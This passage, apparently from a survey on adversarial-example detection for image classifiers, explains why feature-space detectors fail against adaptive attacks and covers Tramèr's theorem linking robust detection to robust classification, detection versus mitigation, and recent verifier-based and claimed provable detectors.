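The attack can also evade detection when there is no label to change. Kaya and colleagues dropped the classification loss and altered pictures of Boeing 747s until their features matched those of Boeing 737s. A test that had always detected the switch from one aircraft to the other then never detected it, even with 300 images. They also attacked ReAct, an out-of-distribution detector that caps unusually large activations. When set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ReAct wrongly accepted 19% of house-number images before the attack and 95% after it, with perturbations limited to only 0.01.

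Finally, they tested four detectors that score one image at a time, using the images already made for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Two are familiar, Feinman and colleagues' density score and The Odds are Odd. The other two are I-Defender, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class's features at the last hidden layer, and JTLA, which combines nearest-neighbour statistics from many layers. The table gives the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of adversarial images, where random guessing would give 95%. It also gives a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates below 20% and is rescaled so that random guessing gives 50%.

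| Detector | False positives, PGD | False positives, Kaya and colleagues' attack | Partial AUROC, PGD | Partial AUROC, Kaya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% | 75% | 53% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% | 77% | 61% |
| The Odds are Odd | 56% | 88% | 71% | 65% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 62% | 60% |

The attack clearly defeated the density detector and badly weakened I-Defender, although it used neither detector's score. The JTLA result is less informative, because JTLA already performed poorly against plain PGD. It did much better against a different standard attack, with a partial AUROC above 90%, so its performance depends heavily on the attack.

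Against The Odds are Odd, the generic attack lowered the partial AUROC by only 6 points, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that detector eliminated detection. The two experiments used different networks and measures, but the results probably differ because Kaya and colleagues matched the features of unmodified images without considering how those features would change under noise. A detector that withstands the generic attack may therefore still fail against one that targets the quantity the detector measures.

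## Why small input changes can produce ordinary-looking features

Nearly every detector described so far accepted some slightly altered images that the classifier mislabelled. Whether such images exist depends largely on the network, because each detector's score depends only on the network's features or outputs. If a small change can place an image's features among those of another class, no score based on those features can reliably tell the altered image from clean ones. In November 2015, before most of the detectors existed, Sabour and colleagues first reported that small changes can do this.

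### Moving one image's features onto another's

The feature-matching attack by Sabour and colleagues, described earlier, moves the features of a source image towards those of a guide image. Their main network was CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier that takes 154,587 pixel values. They tried more than 20,000 pairs of images for the last hidden layer.

They measured success by dividing the altered image's distance from the guide in feature space by the source image's distance from the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress, and 0 means the features match exactly. The table gives the mean ratios at three layers for three L-infinity limits.

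| Layer | Features | Limit 5/255 | Limit 10/255 | Limit 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Second normalization layer | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Last hidden layer | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At the last hidden layer, a change too faint to notice removed 88% of the distance to the guide image. The altered images also had ordinary neighbours there. In a test of 100 pairs, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases and shared at least two in 95%. A Gaussian fitted to the guide's neighbourhood also described the altered images well, but it described images from an ordinary label-changing attack badly. This fits the later pattern, in which detectors caught oblivious attacks and missed adaptive ones.

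Training does not fully explain this effect. When the team replaced CaffeNet's trained weights with random orthonormal ones, the mean ratio at the last hidden layer was still 0.12 for the 10/255 limit. But the method sometimes failed on low-resolution images and handwritten digits unless the changes were large enough to show traces of the guide. This is consistent with the visible distortion that attackers later needed on MNIST.

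Vision transformers, a newer architecture, have the same weakness. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, made changes to images that people could not see, so that their features matched those of other chosen images on several vision transformers. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) applied feature matching to a transformer for medical images and reduced its average accuracy to about 6%.

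### A local linear model

A linear approximation shows why a small change can be enough. Near an image $x$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + W\delta,$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The singular value decomposition splits $W$ into separate channels:

$$W\delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot\delta)\,u_i.$$

A change of length 1 along the input direction $v_i$ moves the features by $\sigma_i$ along the feature direction $u_i$. Suppose the attacker wants a feature shift $\Delta$ with components $a_i$ along the directions $u_i$. The shift is within reach if it has no component in a direction that $W$ cannot produce. The smallest input change that achieves it then has length

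$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}} \;\le\; \frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value among the directions the shift uses.

On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distortion of up to about 1.74. If $\sigma$ is 20, a feature shift of length 5 needs an L2 distortion of at most 0.25, about a seventh of the maximum. The change must also stay within 8/255 on each value, which it does if it is spread evenly over at least 64 of the image's 3,072 values.

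The size of the input change needed to shift a layer's features depends heavily on the direction of the shift. Suppose a layer has two features, with singular values of 20 and 0.5. A shift of (5, 0) requires an input change of size 0.25, but a shift of (3, 4), which has the same length, requires one of about 8. An attacker who only needs to enter the region that the detector accepts can often avoid the direction that requires large input changes, but an attacker who tries to match a particular guide's features exactly cannot.

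Salman and colleagues measured these quantities on the image encoder of ImageBind, which maps 150,528 pixel values to 1,024 features. A few directions had much larger singular values than the rest. The features changed about a hundred times faster along the steps of the matching attack than along random directions, which explains why random noise of the same size has little effect. Some of the sensitive directions are common to many images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed singular vectors for hidden layers from only 64 images. Adding the resulting perturbation to 50,000 images fooled the classifier on more than 60% of them.

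### Counting the constraints

The Jacobian of a layer's $m$ features with respect to the input has at most $m$ nonzero singular values. If 512 features depend on 3,072 pixel values, at least 2,560 independent input directions therefore leave every feature unchanged to first order. For the ImageBind encoder, the minimum is 149,504 directions.

The attacker rarely needs to set every feature to a particular value. Passing the detector requires satisfying one inequality, $A(x') \le \tau$, and reaching a target label among ten classes requires satisfying nine more, one for each rival class. In the linear model, these are ten conditions on 3,072 unknowns. If their gradients are linearly independent, a solution always exists, and 3,062 directions remain free.

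This argument ignores the distortion limit. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors that point in the directions that most help against the classifier and the detector, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The smallest change that gains one unit against the classifier without affecting the anomaly score has length

$$\frac{1}{\sin\theta} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(u\cdot v)^2}}.$$

When $u\cdot v = -0.8$, as in the earlier example of an orthogonal step, the change has length 1.67 instead of 1. At −0.99 the length is 7.1, and at −1 no such change exists. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so for them the detector would barely increase the required length. But Bryniarski and colleagues often found that real gradients were nearly opposed, so a detector can substantially increase the required distortion even though it imposes only one condition.

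Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, tested how many conditions a single perturbation can meet by adding it to many images and requiring each image to reach its own randomly chosen label among 1,000. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 224-by-224 inputs, he succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. He could attack fewer images together at lower resolution or when he averaged the outputs of several networks. Fort set no distortion limit, and the perturbations exceeded the usual 8/255. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one change in pixel space can meet many conditions at once, but not that it can do so within a tight distortion limit.

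### When extra layers help

An exact match at one layer carries through to every later layer, so a detector at layer 14 gives no protection against an exact match at layer 5. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) relies on this property to reduce the study of collisions (pairs of different inputs with the same output) to a single layer.

In practice, attacks match features only approximately, and later layers can amplify the remaining mismatch. If a mismatch of 0.1 at layer 5 lies along a direction that the next layers multiply by 20, it becomes 2 at layer 14. Reading an earlier layer also helps a detector when the attack has matched only a later one, because many different early features lead to the same late features.

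If a detector applies a separate threshold at each layer, each extra layer adds an inequality that the attack must satisfy and usually a term to its penalty. Twenty layers would give 20 inequalities for the scores and nine for the target label, far fewer than the 3,072 input values. A detector that combines the layer scores into one number adds only one inequality, however many layers it uses. Extra layers make evasion harder if their gradients conflict with the classifier's or with each other; otherwise, the attacker has more terms to compute but needs little extra distortion.

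Early layers can have more features than the image has pixel values, so an exact match may leave no free directions. CaffeNet's second convolutional layer is this large, and Sabour and colleagues matched the guide much less closely there. But the number of features does not fully explain the difficulty. The second normalization layer has less than a quarter as many features and gave almost the same ratios, while the third convolutional layer has 64,896 features and allowed a closer match than either.

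### Where the linear model fails

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) note that the linear formula is exact for such a network only while the same units stay active. When a unit switches on or off, $W$ changes.

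Feature matching turns many units on or off. Sabour and colleagues found that, at the fifth convolutional layer, only 33% of the units active for either the source image or the altered image were active for both. They also tested the linear model by computing $W$ once, at the source image, and optimizing the altered image with that fixed approximation. This never reduced the feature-space distance to the guide below 80% of its original value. Optimizing through the real network reduced it to 50% or less, even at the second convolutional layer once the limit on input changes was loose enough.

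So the linear model does not explain these matches on CaffeNet, and it underestimated what an attacker could achieve. A gradient attack recomputes the slope at every step, so it can follow a curved path to features that a single linear approximation would miss. The linear model can also overestimate the attacker. The figure of 0.25 in the CIFAR-10 example holds only if $W$ stays nearly constant over that distance. If the relevant singular value shrinks along the way, the same feature shift requires a larger input change.

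The approximation worked better on ImageBind. Salman and colleagues found that the measured sensitivity along each singular direction agreed with its singular value. The similarity between the features also changed roughly linearly as the input moved in a straight line from an original image to its altered version. This suggests that the approximation is more useful for some networks than others, though similarity is a single number and could hide changes in individual features.

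### Similar features do not imply the same class

Let $R_c$ be the region of feature space that a detector accepts under label $c$. Training and calibration give some assurance that

$$x \text{ belongs to class } c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\in R_c$$

for most clean images. To catch adversarial inputs, the detector needs the converse, that an image whose features lie in $R_c$ belongs to class $c$. Nothing in ordinary training enforces the converse, because the classification loss does not penalize the network for mapping unrelated images to the same place.

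Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* using an invertible network, which keeps all the information in the image until its last step. The final activations consist of 1,000 logits, which determine the label, and a much larger set of values that the classifier ignores. The team combined the logits of one image with the ignored values of another and ran the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the second but had exactly the same logits as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the result does not come from an unusually poor classifier. A gradient attack on a standard ResNet-152 also produced pairs of different-looking images, with logits that matched approximately.

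They call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the image's content changes in a way that matters for the task. It complements the more familiar problem of excessive sensitivity, where the output changes although the content does not. The same altered image can show both. Suppose an attacker slightly changes a picture of a cat so that its features match those of a dog picture. The features have changed too much for such a small edit to the cat picture, and they are also the same as the dog's even though the subject is completely different.

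Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard classification loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on such images, but its error rate rose to 74% when the pixel was absent at test time, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit. For an invertible network, adding a loss that discourages class information in the values the classifier does not use cut the error rate without the pixel from 57% to 35%.

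Research on unfamiliar inputs describes a closely related problem called feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network may map out-of-distribution images into regions occupied by familiar ones, where distance and density scores fail. This can happen without an attacker. An adaptive attack deliberately searches for such overlaps within a small distance of a chosen image.

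### What a bound on sensitivity would add

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the features can move:

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x'-x\|_2.$$

If the nearest features that would be misclassified and pass the detector are at distance $D$, the attacker needs an L2 distortion of at least $D/L$. With $D = 5$ and $L = 20$, this minimum is 0.25. Perturbations within the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74, so for this bound to rule them all out, $L$ would have to be below $5/1.74$, or about 2.9. Halving every feature would lower $L$ but not make the attack harder, because it would also halve $D$ and leave the ratio unchanged.

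Useful bounds are hard to obtain for deep networks. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the weight matrices gives a valid bound for a ReLU network, but ten layers with a largest singular value of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. Roth and colleagues point out that such global bounds can be arbitrarily loose near real data. The calculation is also valid only if it includes every layer. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports that batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, so limiting only the convolutional layers does not limit the whole network.

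Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to input changes near the data, but it does not prove a bound on that sensitivity. Roth and colleagues found that it lowers the singular values of the Jacobian. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) repeated the feature-matching experiment on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They could closely match a target's features while staying near the source image on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained one they could do so only when allowed an L2 distortion far larger than the limit used in training. When they removed the limit on distortion, the altered images came to resemble the target. This is the best evidence here that changing the network can make ordinary-looking features harder to fake, but the experiment used PGD, and a stronger attack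 might do better.

Even a proven upper bound would not make feature distance a reliable guide to class. A network that gives every image the same features satisfies the bound with $L = 0$ and cannot distinguish anything. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that keeping different inputs apart requires a lower bound too:

$$\ell\,\|x'-x\|_2 \le \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2, \qquad \ell > 0.$$

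A layer with fewer features than inputs cannot satisfy this condition everywhere. In the earlier linear example, any of the 2,560 free directions violates it. A layer that keeps the full number of dimensions can satisfy it, but the guarantee then concerns the pixel-space distance between two images, which is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST classifier that was certified to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Within that limit, they edited digits by hand until most people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the edited images because it kept giving the original labels. A detector built on similarly insensitive features could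 accept such an edited digit as an ordinary example of its original class.

A better measure of distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would never make a mistake.

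## Detectors built to resist adaptive attacks, and the limit on them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that one could turn a detector that withstands every attack up to distortion ε into a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so the theorem is a reason to doubt strong claims of robust detection, even when the designers tested the detectors with adaptive attacks.

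### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Treat the classifier and the detector as one function $D$ that returns either a label or the symbol $\bot$, which means "rejected". For a clean image $x$ with true label $y$, Tramèr calls $D$ robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$D(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad D(x') \in \{y, \bot\}\ \text{ whenever } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition on the clean image rules out a detector that rejects everything. The robust accuracy of $D$ is the share of images on which $D$ is robust.

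The theorem comes with a recipe for the classifier. Given an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have altered, the classifier does the following:

1. Run $D$ on $\hat{x}$. If $D$ accepts it, output the label.
2. If $D$ rejects it, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $D$ accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, output a random label.

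To see why this works, suppose that $D$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ and that the attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, its label must be $y$. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come up empty, because the original image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

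$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ that $D$ can only reject it or label it $y$. Since $D$ accepted $x'$, it must have labeled it $y$, so the classifier is right. The classifier is therefore robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where $D$ is robust at $\varepsilon$. It also loses no clean accuracy, because it copies every label $D$ gives.

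A number line shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a picture of a cat is at 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 4. $D$ accepts everything between −1 and 1 as a cat and everything above 4.5 as a dog, and rejects the rest. If the attacker moves the cat to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4, where the only accepted points are cats. If the attacker moves it to 3, the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and may return a dog.

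Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code whose only valid messages are 000 and 111 can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. A receiver who gets 011 knows there was an error, but changing it to the nearest valid message, 111, is wrong if the sender sent 000.

The theorem applies however $D$ computes its score, so it covers density, LID and Mahalanobis detectors alike. The measure of distortion must obey the triangle inequality, as the L2 and L-infinity norms do. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not, so the theorem doesn't extend to patch attacks. The most demanding assumption is that $D$ withstands every image within $\varepsilon$, which no experiment with a finite set of attacks can establish.

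### What the theorem permits one to conclude

The classifier in the proof is not practical. The region that a neural network accepts has a complicated shape, and a search guaranteed to find an accepted image in the ball, if one exists, has to solve an optimization problem that Tramèr calls intractable. Gradient descent might often find such an image, but it would offer no guarantee of finding one.

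The theorem does not rule out robust detectors. People recognise objects despite tiny changes to the pixels, so most researchers already presume that a robust classifier can exist. The theorem gives an explicit way to build one from a robust detector. The construction needs no more training data than the detector used, only more computation to classify each input.

Tramèr argues that this should still surprise us, because the evidence suggests that data, not computation, limits robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. They also found that adversarially trained networks reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. Nobody has shown how to use extra computation to make a classifier much more robust. Tramèr's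 argument is based on experience, and he admits that he doesn't know whether computation could help.

Some mathematical limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. If no classifier can exceed a certain robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$, no detector can exceed it at $2\varepsilon$, because such a detector could be used to build a classifier that breaks the first limit. (The paper gives the detector's distance as $\varepsilon/2$, which appears to be a mistake.) Results showing that a robust classifier would take too much computation to find do not carry over, because the classifier in the proof is allowed unlimited computation.

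### What published detectors were claiming

The theorem's main use is as a check on published results. Many papers report a false-positive rate and a detection rate instead of robust accuracy, but a simple sum gives a lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false-positive rate} + \text{bypass rate}).$$

The bound is pessimistic because one image can be counted under several headings, but it assumes that no attack could bypass the detector more often than the paper's attacks did.

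In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector whose classifier was 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. At a 20% false-positive rate, the detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 4. These figures give a robust accuracy of at least 100 − (5 + 20 + 19) = 56%. The theorem then implies that there is a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distortion of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

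He made this comparison for 14 published detectors. The table shows some of them, mostly ones that earlier sections describe. The last column gives the robust accuracy, at half the distortion, of the best classifiers he could find.

| Detector | Data | Distortion limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
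| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| The Odds are Odd (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one claim implied a better classifier than any then known, but none of the papers announced such an advance. Most of the detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held against all attacks. Robust classifiers that have appeared since 2021 would narrow the gaps between the implied and best known results, but a researcher who claimed 56% when the record was 10% should have suspected that the attack was too weak.

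Some robustness claims can be questioned without a theorem. Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their MNIST detector withstands adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much distortion can often submit a clean image of another digit.

A detector can pass this check and still fail, as the one proposed in The Odds are Odd did. The detector's claimed performance implied a robust accuracy of 66%, well below the 79% already achieved, so the comparison gave no reason to doubt the claim. Logit matching nonetheless reduced its detection rate to zero.

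Yin and colleagues tried to prepare their detector for adaptive attacks, which makes its failure more instructive. Their method, asymmetrical adversarial training, trains each per-class detector against attacks on itself. They tested the defense with a weak attack, and their results implied 90% robust accuracy at an L2 distortion of 0.85, when the record was 66%. The stronger attack by Tramèr and colleagues, described earlier, cut the accuracy to 11%, which shows that training against attacks does not remove the need to test with a strong one.

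### The converse, and a detector with a certificate

Conversely, a classifier $C$ that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector labels $\hat{x}$ with $C$, then searches for an image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that $C$ labels differently, and rejects $\hat{x}$ if it finds one.

Suppose that $C$ gives the correct label $y$ to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, and that an attacker moves $x$ to an image $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon$ that the detector accepts with label $\hat{y}$. The detector accepts $\hat{x}$ with that label only if $C$ gives $\hat{y}$ to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The midpoint of $x$ and $\hat{x}$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so $C$ must label it both $y$ and $\hat{y}$. The two labels are therefore the same, and the attack has failed.

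This detector's robustness lowers its clean accuracy. It accepts a clean image only if $C$'s label stays constant throughout the surrounding ball, so it rejects any clean image too close to a decision boundary. The share of clean images that it accepts and labels correctly equals the *robust* accuracy of $C$, which is usually much lower than $C$'s clean accuracy.

Searching the whole ball is again intractable in general, but the detector can use a certified classifier instead. Such a classifier comes with a procedure that tries to prove that no change to a given image, up to a certain size, can alter its label. The detector accepts the image if the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise. The procedure sometimes fails on images whose labels are stable, so the detector rejects more images than it needs to.

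Zhang and colleagues published a classifier in 2020 that has a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 4/255. A detector built from it would have a certificate at 8/255 for the same 39% of test images. No adaptive attack, including any not yet invented, could make the detector accept a wrong label for those images by changing them within that limit. The certificate does not cover the other 61% of images, or changes larger than 8/255 in any pixel value. The detector would also reject or mislabel 61% of clean images.

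In 2021 Sheikholeslami and colleagues proposed an efficient, purpose-built certified detector for CIFAR-10. In the table, from Tramèr, it did about as well as the classifier of Zhang and colleagues did at half the distortion.

| Detector's limit | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

At these settings, the option to reject inputs doubles the distortion that a defender can certify against but brings no further benefit. The close match supports the idea that progress in detection and progress in classification go together, though Tramèr cautions that the comparison is weaker evidence for certified defenses. Extra computation can help these defenses, because with unlimited time a defender could certify any robust image by checking every point around it.

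### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two approaches without the distortion limit or the intractable search. They describe a defense as an exchange in three rounds:

1. The defender trains a model $f$ and gives it to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, which can be anything at all.
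3. The defender responds to the batch.

In a defense by detection, with high probability, either the defender flags the batch or $f$ makes few errors on it. In a defense by mitigation, the defender also supplies its own answers, and either it flags the batch or those answers contain few errors. Both kinds must not flag batches of ordinary data. The attacker and the defender run in polynomial time, and Gluch and Goldwasser measure each side's resources mainly by the number of labelled examples it uses.

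For classification tasks, a detection defense exists exactly when a mitigation defense does. To turn a detection defense into a mitigation defense, the defender returns the labels from $f$ as its answers, along with the detector's flag. For the other direction, the defender compares the mitigation defense's answers with the labels from $f$ and flags the batch if too many differ. If $f$ is wrong on many inputs and the defense's answers are right, the two must disagree on those inputs, because each input has only one correct label.

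The lemma allows a "mitigating" defense to refuse to answer, so the step from detection to mitigation hardly changes the defense. Unlike the construction in Tramèr's proof, this step does not produce a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly, but it needs no intractable search and roughly preserves the running time and the amount of data. The two results therefore don't conflict.

The equivalence breaks down when an input can have many valid answers, as in text generation. Two good models may then disagree without either being wrong, so disagreement is no longer evidence of an error. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial generative task that can be defended by mitigation but not by detection. Each valid answer in the task is itself a harder question. An attacker feeds the model its own answers until the model fails, and encryption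 hides how hard the final question is. The defender cannot recognise the hard question but can still answer it, using about the square root of the number of examples used in training.

For classifiers, the useful part of the lemma is the step from mitigation to detection, which describes how to build a detector. The defender trains a second model that withstands attacks better than the first, and treats an input as suspicious when the two models disagree on it.

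### A verifier trained against attacks on itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, built a detector along these lines. They keep an ordinary classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to judge its labels. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. If the classifier predicts class $\hat{y}$ and the verifier gives that class the probability $p(\hat{y}\mid x)$, the anomaly score is

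$$A(x) = 1 - p(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images score above it. Suppose the classifier labels an image "dog", while the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3. The score is 0.7, so if the threshold for dogs is 0.8, the detector accepts the image even though the verifier would have labeled it "cat".

On a balanced set of clean CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier was 93.4% accurate and the verifier 85.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.7% of the images. The detector rejected only 5.6%, so it accepted some images on which they disagreed. Rejecting every disagreement would raise the false-positive rate, but accepting some lets an attacker look for adversarial inputs that pass the detector even though the classifier and verifier disagree.

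During training, the team repeatedly attacks both networks and teaches the verifier to recover the true label. For a clean image with label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $r$, the training attack looks for an image $u$ within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 that minimizes

$$L_{\text{classifier}}(u, r) - L_{\text{verifier}}(u, y) + 0.05\,G(u, r).$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true label. The term $G$ makes the image's hidden activations resemble those of genuine members of class $r$. To compute $G$, the team picks up to 256 activations per class that best distinguish genuine members from adversarial images aimed at that class, and records their typical values as the class's "signature". The verifier then trains on both clean and attacked images, with an extra term that keeps its outputs on clean images close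 to the classifier's.

After training, the detector no longer uses the signatures. It reads only the outputs of the two networks, so it is not strictly a feature-space detector. The comparison is still useful because the baselines include adaptive attacks on feature-based detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector through its own score, at the same limit of 8/255, and counted only images that reached a preassigned wrong label. The table also includes a Carlini-Wagner-style attack on the verifier, with an L2 limit of 3.0. Diagonal Mahalanobis is a simplified Mahalanobis score that treats the features as uncorrelated.

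| Data | Verifier: AUROC, L-infinity PGD | Verifier: bypass, L-infinity PGD | Diagonal Mahalanobis: bypass, L-infinity PGD | Verifier: bypass, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 57% | 100% | 96% |
| SVHN | 81% | 57% | 97% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 80% | 51% | 99.7% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, the diagonal Mahalanobis detector's AUROC under attack was 0.55%, meaning it almost always scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. A logistic regression on hidden activations missed 98% of the attacks, and two detectors based on the classifier's confidence missed more than 99%. The verifier did far better than any of them, but it still missed more than half of the attacks on every data set.

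Almost all of the improvement came from training on attacks against the verifier. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out this training in a CIFAR-10 experiment, the AUROC fell from 81.66% to 0.98% and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The second network alone gave almost no protection, which agrees with what Carlini and Wagner found for the detector networks of 2017.

The signatures, by contrast, made detection worse. A version trained without them had an AUROC of 83% on CIFAR-10 and a bypass rate of 51%, compared with 79% and 57% for the full method. They did improve accuracy on clean images. Perhaps the camouflage term uses some of the training attack's limited distortion to change activations that the finished detector never checks, so the verifier learns from weaker examples.

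### How strong is the verifier?

The L2 results suggest that the verifier learned to resist little beyond the changes it saw in training. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-positive rate, it detected only 2.7% of the L2 attacks, so it was less likely to flag an attacked image than a clean one.

The size of the perturbation may matter here as much as the choice of norm. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, so the L2 attack could use much larger perturbations than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 images are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels. If the team used them at full size, the training limit allowed an L2 norm of up to 5.2, and an attack limited to 3.0 was comparatively small. That would explain why the bypass rate there was only 38%. An L2 attack limited to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 would help separate the effects of size and norm.

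The L-infinity figures probably overstate the defense's robustness too. Three attacks gave almost the same bypass rate on CIFAR-10, between 57.1% and 57.5%. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three optimize against the classifier and verifier together by similar gradient steps, and one is the same PGD refinement run from a stronger starting point. The three did not include the selective and orthogonal attacks, which have beaten joint objectives before. The attacks also had to reach a preassigned label, which is harder than reaching any wrong one.

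The classifier's error on the full CIFAR-10 test set was 7.0%, the false-positive rate was 5.6% and the bypass rate was 57.2%. Tramèr's sum of these rates implies a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, which corresponds to a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier of 2021 reached 79% at 4/255, so the claim is believable.

The verifier's figure is also unimpressive as a measure of security. Under Tramèr's definition, a classifier that never rejects an input counts as a detector, and it is robust on an image if it labels every nearby point correctly. The best classifier of 2021 had 59% robust accuracy even at the looser limit of 10/255, about twice the verifier's figure. The comparison is rough, since the networks and attacks differ and the sum somewhat understates the verifier's robustness. But a defender who cares mainly about withstanding attacks would apparently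 do better to replace the classifier than to add the verifier. The verifier suits a defender who wants to keep an existing classifier and most of its accuracy on clean images.

### A claimed proof of detection

The verifier has no guarantee, but Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, claim one for a detector that compares an image's surroundings in two spaces. These are a network's usual feature space and a coarsened pixel space, in which every pixel value is rounded to a prime number. For example, a value of 0.38 is multiplied by 100 to give 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel position determines whether the detector rounds the value to 0.37 or 0.41.

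Small changes often disappear in the rounding, while the features may change a lot. The detector finds the image's neighbours in both spaces and measures the mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one set of points to the distances within another. It also compares the mix of class labels among the neighbours. Measurements at a local and a global scale give six numbers, which a support vector machine uses to classify the image as adversarial or clean. Against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, it was more than 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 in 12 of 13 cases.

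The central theorem states that, with high probability, the squared mismatch for a perturbed image differs from that of the clean image by at least

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{adv}},\, \tau_{\text{clean}},\, 0).$$

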